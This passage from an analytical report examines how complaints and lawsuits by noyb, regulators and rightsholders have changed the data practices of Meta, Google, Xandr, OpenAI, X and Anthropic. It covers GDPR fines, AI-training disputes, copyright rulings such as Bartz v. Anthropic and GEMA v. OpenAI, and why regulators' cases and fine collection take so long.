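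The case went to Austria's Supreme Court three times and cost more than €200,000, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta's personalized ads unlawful* (2025). It also led to a second ruling from the Court of Justice, in October 2024, that a social network cannot use all the data it has about someone for advertising without limits on time or type. This ruling also applies to other companies and covers both how much data they may use and how they ask for it.

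The Austrian Supreme Court gave its final judgment on 26 November 2025 and published it on 18 December, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court gives one man total access to his Meta data*. Meta had previously let Schrems download the data it considered relevant. The Court ordered it to give him all his data by 31 December, along with the data's source, recipients and purpose. It rejected Meta's trade secrets claim because the company had not argued the point properly, according to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025). Schrems also received €500 in damages, but the litigation cost more than €200,000.

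Meta answered that the case concerned practices from more than a decade ago and that it had since spent over €8 billion on privacy. It also said it no longer used sensitive data to personalise advertising, bbc.bm reported. Part of this answer is reasonable, because the Court had assessed the situation as of 2020. In January 2022 Meta removed options that had let advertisers target people by their interest in subjects such as health, religion and politics. It made the change worldwide and cited concerns from civil rights experts and policymakers, so the Austrian case is at most one of several causes. Removing these options also does not show what Meta's own systems infer about users.

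The order to stop personalised advertising covers only advertisements directed at Schrems, according to MLex's *Meta loses 11-year landmark data access case in Austria* (2025). Meta could comply by changing how it treats his account alone. noyb expects the disclosure to reveal how the company handles everyone's data, and Schrems's lawyer regards €500 as a realistic lower figure for many other cases pending in Europe. Such claims could become expensive if thousands of users bring them, though each would need a claimant and probably a lawyer.

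A 2018 complaint to the DPC may change Meta's practice for far more people. Another individual complained that Facebook had refused him access to his data in "Hive", its data warehouse. The DPC's preliminary draft decision proposes fines of up to €430 million and an order affecting how Meta handles access requests generally. Ireland's High Court rejected Meta's challenge to the draft in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). If the order survives, Meta will probably have to build a process for handling requests from every user who asks for their data.

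### Google's inbox and Grindr's users

In August 2022 noyb complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, that Google was showing advertisements among Gmail messages without consent. The CNIL then inspected Gmail and the process for creating a Google account, and found that users creating accounts had not validly consented to advertising cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a browser. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and gave the company six months to obtain valid consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

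Google said it had already spent two years making it easier for new users to decline personalised advertising and changing how Gmail presented advertisements. The CNIL agreed that an October 2023 change had improved the choice for new users, but still found the information Google gave them inadequate. This change came after the complaint and well before the fine, so the investigation probably influenced it. It can affect data use, because Google has to stop personalising advertisements for people who decline, whereas redesigning inbox advertisements does not affect data use by itself. noyb deserves credit for the Gmail complaint, but the CNIL examined account creation and chose the penalties.

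The Norwegian case concerned information that could put people in danger. When someone opened the gay dating app Grindr, advertising companies received data about them during real-time bidding, an automated auction for advertising space on the screen. Xandr, one of those companies, now part of Microsoft, received at least an advertising identifier, an internet address and the fact that the person used Grindr. On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet fined it NOK 92 million, about €8.5 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarises the main finding, that Xandr relied on invalid consent obtained by Grindr and should have checked it.

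Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions. Datatilsynet replied that the company had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It also found that Xandr had deleted records about its use of Grindr data while it knew of the investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The authority calculated the maximum fine from Xandr's own turnover, which gave a ceiling of €20 million, whereas four per cent of Microsoft's turnover would have been more than €9 billion. On its own, the €8.5 million fine is unlikely to have much influence on a company of Microsoft's size.

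The more useful change came years earlier, after the Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded body, complained about Grindr and five advertising companies, including Xandr, on 14 January 2020. The council supported its claims with technical tests. Twitter, which owned one of the five companies, suspended Grindr from its advertising network almost at once. Grindr launched a new consent system in Norway on 8 April, twelve weeks after the complaint. The timing suggests that the complaint and its publicity contributed. Datatilsynet's decision covers only the period before the new system, so it does not establish that the new system worked. A Norwegian appeal court upheld a separate fine against Grindr in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations*.

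noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) presents the Xandr complaint as one that noyb filed, while the Council's *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint* (Kaldestad, 2026) credits both organisations. Datatilsynet's decision records that the Council lodged the complaint on behalf of a Norwegian user, so the main credit belongs to the Council, with noyb as its partner.

### Independent studies of the GDPR

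Economists have found larger changes in data use across the wider economy than these cases suggest. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones, using records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26 per cent less data and doing 15 per cent less computing than expected from the comparison. New privacy notices can't explain these changes in what companies did with data.

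Refusal also has measurable effects when people have a real chance to refuse. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe about 12.5 per cent fewer consumers. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, partly because people who had hidden by deleting their cookies could now opt out altogether. The result supports litigants who ask for a usable refusal button, even though the button changes only the interface.

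The large platforms fared better than their smaller competitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook. By the end of 2018, websites' use of suppliers had returned to its earlier level. These figures predate almost all the large fines, so they provide little evidence about whether later enforcement made companies more cautious.

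All three studies measure the effect of the law as a whole, so none can isolate the effect of complaints by noyb or anyone else. They also use data on websites, a tracking company and cloud customers, gathered from outside the largest platforms. Nobody has comparable measurements of the data that Meta and Google hold about their own users, so the main evidence is the companies' statements, regulators' findings and occasional court-ordered disclosures.

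## What have cases about training data changed?

Privacy regulators have delayed AI training in Europe and made it easier for people to refuse it. Copyright claimants have won far more money, including $1.5 billion from a single developer. Both kinds of case have had much less effect on models that companies had already trained.

Developers train a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection, which usually includes personal data and copyrighted work. They can easily delete a file from the collection, but they have no reliable way to remove one person's posts from a finished model. Anyone who wants to keep data out of a model therefore has most to gain by acting before training begins.

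### Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model, Llama, on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the European Economic Area. The DPC (2025) later wrote that it had found several problems with the plan and raised them with Meta.

Meta carried on preparing, and on 22 May it began telling users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. It relied on legitimate interests, the legal ground that the Court of Justice had refused to accept for Meta's personalised advertising a year earlier. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* (2024) reports that users could object through an online form, which they could open only after logging in. The form asked for a reason, but Meta generally confirmed an objection within seconds even if the user gave none. An objection covered only future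 use, and Meta could still use photos of the person that somebody else had posted.

Norway's data protection authority said publicly on 4 June that it doubted the plan was legal. Two days later noyb (2024) filed complaints in 11 countries, the Norwegian one jointly with the Norwegian Consumer Council. noyb asked each country's authority to start the GDPR's urgency procedure and halt the plan before 26 June. It argued that Meta needed people's consent and that the new policy let Meta use almost everything it had collected since 2007, public or private, for an undefined "AI technology". It also pointed out that Meta had previously said it could not separate Europeans' data from other people's, or sensitive data from the rest, which would make it hard for Meta to promise to leave either out.

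Meta answered on 10 June that it was being more open about its training than other companies had been, and that models trained without European material would serve Europeans badly. It also said it would use only public content and nothing from minors. By the DPC's account, Meta had already described these limits in March, so noyb probably forced Meta to state its plan more clearly but not to narrow it.

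On 12 June the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), which supervises Meta's German office, advised people to object before the deadline. It had received "numerous inquiries and several complaints", according to its *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). Meta agreed on 14 June to pause its plans. The DPC (2024) said this followed "intensive engagement" between it and Meta. The UK's ICO had also asked for a pause and welcomed Meta's agreement the same day in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

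Meta said the pause meant that Europeans would have to do without its AI services for the time being. Its promise to pause was not legally binding because, as noyb noted at the time, Meta had not changed its privacy policy.

### Opinion 28/2024 and the restart

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, so that authorities across Europe would judge AI training by the same criteria. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. The opinion addressed the legal questions on which Meta's plan depended, but did not rule on the plan itself.

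According to the opinion, a developer can't assume that a trained model is anonymous. The GDPR stops applying to the model only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant. Authorities have to check this case by case.

Under the opinion, legitimate interests can also justify training, a principle that the European Commission has since proposed to write into the GDPR. The developer's interest must be lawful and clearly defined, the developer must be unable to achieve its aim with less personal data, and people's rights must not outweigh the interest. The last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they posted something. The EDPB suggests safeguards that can improve a developer's position, including removing identifying details, leaving time between notifying people and using their data, letting them object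 without giving a reason, and filtering what the model produces.

If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, order it to delete part of the data or, where proportionate, to erase the whole model. Another company should check how the developer made the model before using it.

The opinion helped noyb by confirming that authorities can impose a severe sanction, but it weakened noyb's main argument, that Meta had to obtain consent.

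Meta sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025 and announced on 14 April that it would go ahead. The DPC collected comments from the other authorities and made recommendations, which Meta largely adopted.

| | Plan of June 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Users' choice | Object, or Meta uses their posts | Object, or Meta uses their posts |
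| Objection form | Asked for a reason | Easier to use, worked inside the apps, reason optional |
| Time to object before training | About five weeks | More than a year in total |

Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering both the training data and the model's answers, and it told users how to make all their old posts private. These safeguards were an improvement, but Meta kept the legal basis and the opt-out, and someone who ignored the notices was in much the same position as before. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it concludes that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. Unlike Meta's statement of June 2024, the announcement covered people's conversations with Meta's AI as well as their public posts.

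### Attempts to stop the training in court

noyb tried a different approach in 2025. On 14 May it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, and threatened to seek an injunction as a qualified organisation under the Representative Actions Directive. In the letter's announcement, noyb argued that an injunction would also force Meta to delete any model it had trained unlawfully, and the whole model if European data was mixed with other data. It added that damages of €500 for each of about 400 million European users would come to €200 billion.

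The arithmetic is right, but no court has come close to such an award. Schrems litigated for 11 years to win €500 for himself. noyb's more practical argument was that Meta could ask for consent and would have enough data even if only a tenth of its users agreed, since competitors such as OpenAI and the French developer Mistral build good models without access to Facebook's posts. Meta has a reason to resist, because few people may agree to something that doesn't directly benefit them.

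noyb did not follow the letter with a lawsuit, although noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* describes collective redress as the organisation's main new approach to enforcement.

The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning on 30 April 2025 and applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction on 12 May. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. On a preliminary review, the judges held that Meta had a legitimate interest that outweighed users' rights, partly because it used only public posts and let people object.

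The evidence behind this decision was thin. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch (2025) drew on the accounts of two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the claimant's side. They said the judges felt they would probably have to agree with the DPC, which had published a one-page statement on Meta's improvements the night before. If their account is right, the court treated that statement almost as a legal opinion, although it cites no article of the GDPR and doesn't call the training lawful. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that the regulator "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data.

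The Hamburg authority had told the court that it had serious concerns and would start an urgency procedure to stop Meta in Germany. After the judgment, it dropped that plan on 27 May, citing the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then applied to a court in Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June, a month after the training had begun. The court dismissed the application in August because the matter was no longer urgent enough for an interim order. The two rulings leave litigants little time in which to bring a strong case. The Cologne claimant acted before the training began and had to rely on promises and documents that nobody could yet test. There was more to examine when SOMI applied, but by then it was too late for an interim order.

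Both cases concerned interim relief, so the question of legality is still open. noyb, which was not a party in Cologne, stressed in *Meta AI* (2025) that a final decision would come in the main proceedings. Computer Weekly later reported that the consumer organisation was still considering whether to pursue those proceedings.

As of 1 November 2026, the complaint against Meta in Ireland was still pending, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). The DPC had expected Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. It now expects the report only once Meta has completed a training run with European data, which implies that Meta had not finished one when the DPC wrote its annual report. Cole (2026) explains in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* how people in the EU and UK can still object. But an objection covers only what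 the person objecting has posted. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian authority told Digi.no that it is almost impossible to be sure that Meta isn't using your data, even if you delete your accounts, because other people may have posted about you.

### How much credit noyb deserves

On the evening of the pause, noyb (2024) announced a preliminary win "in response to 11 noyb complaints". The timing supports this, since the pause came eight days after noyb filed. The group called its complaints and the public reaction of other authorities the "obvious explanation". This is a reasonable inference, but noyb did not know what the DPC had said to Meta.

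There is some evidence against the view that noyb's complaints led Meta to pause. The Norwegian authority had expressed doubts before noyb filed anything. Meta also paused in the UK, where noyb had made no complaint and where the ICO said it was passing on users' concerns. The UK comparison is weak evidence, though, because Meta may have found it simpler to pause in both places at once.

The DPC's account is also incomplete, because it had known about the plan since March and its questions had not stopped Meta from announcing a start date. The main change in the three weeks after Meta notified users was the public and regulatory reaction. noyb's complaints made that reaction more threatening, because they gave ten authorities besides the DPC an occasion to act on their own. Meta had reason to take this seriously after Norway's 2023 ban on its behavioural advertising, which the EDPB had extended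 to the whole European Economic Area.

noyb therefore deserves part of the credit for the pause, shared with the authorities and the many users who complained. Meta might have paused without noyb, but perhaps not before 26 June. The changes of 2025 owe more to the DPC, which negotiated them and requested the opinion on which they drew. They also fell well short of what noyb had wanted.

In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train its own AI models on European members' data from November. After discussions with the regulator, it agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period. It also strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18 and added filters against sensitive information, such as posts about trade unions. These changes kept data out of training automatically, while most of Meta's new notices and forms did so only if users acted on them. The DPC attributes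 the changes to its own recommendations, so a regulator can evidently get such results in private. But LinkedIn had also seen Meta lose 11 months, which may have made it more cooperative.

### Two cases that regulators began

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, gave users no notice comparable to Meta's. Many of them learned from another user's viral post that X was, by default, using their posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. In August 2024 the DPC urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop this. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI training before. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the public posts by Europeans that it had been processing since May. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the case ended.

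noyb filed complaints against X on 12 August, in eight countries according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024). By then X had already agreed to the suspension, so the credit for it belongs to the DPC.

X's permanent promise covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and left open what should happen to any model already trained on them. The court case did not settle whether X could train on other posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts for AI training.

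At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check for Italian users. The order most likely caused all three changes, because OpenAI could not restore the service in Italy until it had satisfied the Garante, and it introduced the age check only there.

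These changes outlasted the penalty. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. Even before the annulment, the four weeks without Italian customers had done more than the fine to change the product.

Like Meta's, ChatGPT's new objection form affected only what OpenAI could use in future. The Garante did not make OpenAI retrain the models behind the service.

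### Copyright cases in the United States

Non-profits play a smaller part in copyright cases. Rightsholders such as novelists, news publishers, music organisations and a legal database company brought most of them. Their aims also differ from noyb's, since many would be happy for developers to use their work if they were paid for it.

The American cases depend mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying and whether it produces something new, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

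Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup gave a split ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He held that training a language model on books was fair use, because Anthropic used them to teach the model to write something different. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of millions of printed books, which it had bought and cut from their bindings. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries to keep in a permanent collection, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with the files.

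The judge then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other rightsholders, which greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. US law lets a copyright owner claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the copying was deliberate, without proving a loss. The final list had about 482,000 works, so the possible damages ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before lawyers' fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

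The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and kept the right to sue if a model reproduces their books.

The case probably didn't cause Anthropic's most important change of practice, its move to buying printed books. The company had hired someone to run that programme in February 2024, six months before the authors sued. Fear of litigation may still have contributed, because Alsup wrote that Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons", and authors were already suing other developers by then. The ruling and the settlement together make using pirate libraries look expensive to those developers.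 Authors gained less for the future than the size of the settlement suggests, because under Alsup's reasoning a company can buy one second-hand copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had argued the case badly. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books and reduce sales of the originals, but the authors had offered almost no evidence of this. The ruling applies only to those 13 people, and later claimants can learn from it what to prove.

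ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, lost a similar argument on appeal. It had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, and Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that the copying was not fair use. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains that the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI. Chatbot developers can therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to them, but it should worry a company that trains a product on a competitor's work in order to replace that work.

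### Copyright cases in Europe

EU law has no general fair use rule, but it allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has opted out. European courts have to decide whether this exception covers language models.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them almost word for word in reply to simple requests. A year later the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that a memorised text inside a model is a copy under copyright law, and that the exception for data mining did not cover it. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, to disclose information about its use of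 the lyrics and to pay damages.

The reasoning in the Munich judgment goes further than the reasoning in the American cases, because it concerns the contents of the model. A developer can prevent a chatbot from quoting a song by filtering its answers, but the memorised lyrics remain in the model. The judgment was open to appeal, but if higher courts agree with it, a developer may have to remove the lyrics through retraining, license them or stop offering the model in Germany.

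The EU's Court of Justice is considering a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 one of the court's Advocates General, who advise the judges, suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reads this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. A similar judgment would apply throughout the EU, and developers could probably comply with much of it by improving their filters.

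Norwegian media companies got the quickest result. In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts that let it use content from linked websites to "train" its products, among other purposes. The companies feared that Meta could then collect every article, photo and video they published, including paywalled ones. They went to court in the last week of October. Their trade association's director complained that Meta was using their investments to build AI services that "compete with them directly", according to Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026). On 28 October the Oslo District Court ruled in their favour, according to MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). Meta may not introduce the new terms until the courts make a final decision on whether they are lawful.

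Meta made some of its concessions in response to publicity alone. After journalists reported on the terms and business owners protested, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to its advertising and business products. Cole points out that the revised wording still gives Meta wide discretion.

### Speed, money and changes in practice

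Privacy cases have produced results faster than copyright cases. Meta paused eight days after noyb's complaints, X conceded within days, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT in about four weeks. In copyright, the Bartz ruling took ten months, the Munich judgment a year, and the Kadrey ruling almost two years. Thomson Reuters waited more than six years for its appeal decision.

The difference between the privacy and copyright cases comes more from what people asked for than from the law. The privacy regulators wanted a company to stop something planned or ongoing, while most copyright claimants wanted compensation for past copying. When the Norwegian publishers asked a court to block terms that had not yet taken effect, they got an order within the week. The Cologne court also ruled quickly, in 11 days, but in Meta's favor.

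Copyright claimants have obtained far more money than privacy claimants. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is larger than any GDPR fine to date, and it goes to rightsholders and their lawyers instead of a government. None of the privacy cases described here against Meta, X and OpenAI has so far led to a penalty that survived in court. American copyright law sets a minimum sum for each work, so a claim covering a few hundred thousand books is very large. Someone whose posts were used to train Llama has to prove damage, which may be worth a few hundred euros at most. Even $1.5 billion may not deter the largest developers, since Anthropic announced $13 billion in new funding the same week it disclosed the settlement.

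Practice has changed less than the speed or the money suggests. European users got clearer notices, working objection forms and, in LinkedIn's case, a narrower selection of data. Copyright litigation led to the destruction of one company's pirated files and gave others a reason to buy or license what they use. Outsiders can't easily check whether they have done so, because most developers keep their training data secret.

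None of these cases made Meta, X, OpenAI or Anthropic permanently withdraw or retrain a language model. ROSS closed its service in early 2021, before the courts had ruled on fair use. It blamed the cost of the lawsuit and its difficulty raising money.

Outside language models, litigants and regulators have occasionally got companies to delete models or agree to retire them. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. In November 2025 Warner Music settled its copyright suit against Suno, whose AI generates songs, and Suno agreed to retire its existing models after launching licensed ones in 2026. The agreement was part of a licensing deal, so Suno could keep offering its product until the new models were ready.

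## Why do cases take so long, and what can regulators handle?

Regulators got quick results from Meta, X and OpenAI over AI training, but most privacy cases against large technology companies take years. The investigation is slow, and the company's appeal can take just as long. Regulators have too few staff for their workload. More money would probably speed up their investigations, but it would not shorten the appeals.

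### Caseloads and the 1.3 per cent figure

In October 2026, noyb listed 890 cases, of which 408 (46 per cent) were still pending. Most of the pending cases are probably several years old, because noyb now files few new complaints. It filed 21 under the GDPR in 2025, and at that rate filing 408 would take 19 years.

noyb puts much of the blame on the authorities. By its count, an average of 1.3 per cent of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The national rates that noyb took from EDPB statistics vary enormously. Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84 per cent, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03 per cent. France was at 0.10 per cent and Ireland at 0.26 per cent.

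These rates are a poor guide to a large company's risk. France and Ireland are both near the bottom of the list, yet Ireland imposed more in fines than any other country, and France's authority fined Google €325 million in 2025. Fines from a single authority can also vary widely. Luxembourg's authority imposed six fines in 2025, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). In 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, more than 4,000 times the largest of those six.

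Most complaints to the DPC have nothing to do with how technology companies design their products. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, including requests for advice, and 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process. The largest group of complaints, 42 per cent, came from people who had asked an organisation for their data and were unhappy with the response. The DPC found that most of these disputes had begun as something else, such as a quarrel with an employer, a disagreement about money or poor customer service. When organisations ignored its letters, officials visited them, making 13 visits that year to places including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Many complaints end once the DPC explains the law to one side or the other, and a fine would make little sense in those cases.

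By contrast, all four large inquiries that the DPC concluded in 2025 ended in a fine: €530 million for TikTok and between €98,000 and €550,000 for three Irish public bodies. Four cases are a tiny sample, and the DPC presumably opens a large inquiry only when it suspects something serious. Still, a frontier developer's chance of a fine is probably low when one person complains about it and much higher once an authority has opened a large inquiry. The 1.3 per cent average describes neither situation. It also counts fines that companies never paid, so a company can't use it as the probability of paying when it works out a fine's expected cost.

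noyb contrasts data protection with traffic law. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, while Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison flatters the traffic police, who have cameras that measure the offence. But noyb has a point about simple breaches, such as an access request that a company never answered, which authorities could handle in a standard way. A complaint about AI training is much harder to standardise, since the EDPB expects authorities to examine case by case whether a model contains personal data.

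AI is also adding to the workload. New cases at the DPC rose by 45 per cent in 2025. The DPC says many complainants used AI tools, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. Some of the resulting requests were inaccurate or invalid. The DPC closed 11,734 cases that year, about 4,400 fewer than it received.

### How long the large cases have taken

| Case | Started | DPC's decision | Time taken | Latest position |
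|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, forced consent | Complaint, May 2018 | December 2022, €210 million | 4 years 7 months | Under appeal |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | Complaint, 2018 | October 2024, €310 million | About 6 years | Supreme Court to hear preliminary issues |
| Google, location data | Inquiry, February 2020 | September 2026, €403 million | 6 years 7 months | Google is challenging the fine |
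| Meta, transfers to the US | Inquiry, August 2020 | May 2023, €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months | Under appeal |
| TikTok, transfers to China | Inquiry, 2021 | April 2025, €530 million | About 3½ years | Under appeal |

The Google case began with complaints from several European consumer groups, including BEUC. The DPC then opened its own inquiry, which covered Google's conduct from 25 May 2018 to 4 February 2020. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a fine and gave Google six months to bring its use of location data into line with the law. By then, the latest conduct it had examined was more than six and a half years old. A decision that late can still settle a point of law, but users have lived with the practice in the meantime, and the company may have redesigned the product several times.

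Google went to court within weeks, as The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports. LinkedIn's appeal suggests how long that could take. It was filed in November 2024 against a decision in a case that began with a complaint by a French non-profit. The following June, the High Court agreed to settle four preliminary questions before considering whether LinkedIn had broken the law, including how closely a court should review the DPC's decisions and whether a company can introduce evidence it never showed the regulator. The High Court spent three days on these questions in December 2025. In October 2026, more than eight years after the GDPR took effect, Irish courts were still working out what sort of appeal a fined company can bring, and the questions were on their way to the Supreme Court, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court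 to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

Some of this delay should happen only once, because the answers will apply to other companies' appeals. Meta wanted to influence those answers, so it asked the High Court to try the same questions in two of its own cases, but the judge refused because this would duplicate the work. In another case, Meta asked for its appeal to wait until the EU courts had dealt with WhatsApp's. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in May 2025 and said judges should grant such pauses sparingly.

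### Why most Irish fines are unpaid

By April 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The DPC's *Fines* lists each one. The largest fine paid was Meta's €17 million from March 2022, which makes up most of the money collected. Every larger fine on the list was under appeal. Twitter paid €450,000, and the others who paid were mainly banks, councils and other public bodies. Google's fine in September 2026 raised the total imposed to more than €4.4 billion.

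Irish law explains the gap. A company has 28 days to appeal after the DPC notifies it of a decision. If it doesn't appeal, the DPC must ask a court to confirm the fine before it can demand payment within a further 28 days. If it does, the DPC can't collect anything until the courts have finished with the case. Large technology companies had appealed 13 of 15 decisions, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

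The DPC has given its critics the same explanation. It told reporters that the law prevents it from collecting a fine during an appeal, that it regards none of the fines as uncollectable, and that many of them depend on WhatsApp's case in the EU courts (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026)). This is a good answer to the charge that the DPC is too timid to collect its fines, but it doesn't make the fines a stronger deterrent. For more than five years, WhatsApp has kept the €225 million that the DPC fined it in August 2021. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's part in that decision, but did not decide whether the challenge was right.

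An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order to change a practice, so a company that wants a delay has to persuade a judge, as TikTok did. In April 2025 the DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its transfers of Europeans' data to China into line with the law or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that it would have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and that it could not undo those steps if it later won. In November 2025 the judge put the orders on hold but required TikTok to tell its users more about the transfers and do what it reasonably could to get the appeal heard quickly. The DPC took the matter to the Supreme Court. By June 2026 it was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

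### The annulment of Amazon's fine

Courts can also cancel a fine. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over personalised advertising. The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

The court agreed with the CNPD that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for its advertising and had not informed people properly. But it annulled the fine because the CNPD had not considered whether Amazon was at fault. The EU's Court of Justice had established that requirement in case law developed after the CNPD's decision. The court sent the case back, and the CNPD must now decide whether Amazon acted deliberately or negligently and whether to fine it at all, according to MLex's *Amazon sees Luxembourg appeals court annul €746 million GDPR fine* (2026).

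Both sides presented this as a success. Chronicle.lu (2026) quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the court had "recognised our position". The CNPD (2026) answered that its main action had worked, because Amazon had complied with its order before the court heard the case. The CNPD has the better argument if the aim was to change what Amazon does with data, because Amazon changed its advertising practices even though it has so far paid nothing.

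The annulment also shows that the longer a case takes, the greater the risk that the law will change before it ends. The CNPD decided the case in 2021, and the law on fines changed while Amazon was appealing. An authority can avoid this particular mistake in future by recording why it thinks a company was negligent, but it can't anticipate every later ruling.

Headline totals for fines look much smaller once these appeals are taken into account. By noyb's count, EU authorities imposed €4.29 billion in fines from 2018 to 2023. Irish fines that were still under appeal in April 2026 account for about €2.84 billion of that, and Amazon's fine accounts for another €746 million. More than four-fifths of the total was therefore either unpaid or annulled. A fine may influence other companies before anyone pays it, as noyb's survey of data protection professionals suggested, but those companies can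 also learn from court reports that fines are being appealed or annulled.

### Budgets, staff and expertise

The DPC had €29.12 million to spend in 2025, two-thirds of it on pay. Its workforce grew from 196 at the start of 2023 to 295 three years later. According to Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, about a quarter of its staff handle complaints, and the DPC expects more than 20,000 complaints in 2026, a figure that apparently includes other queries.

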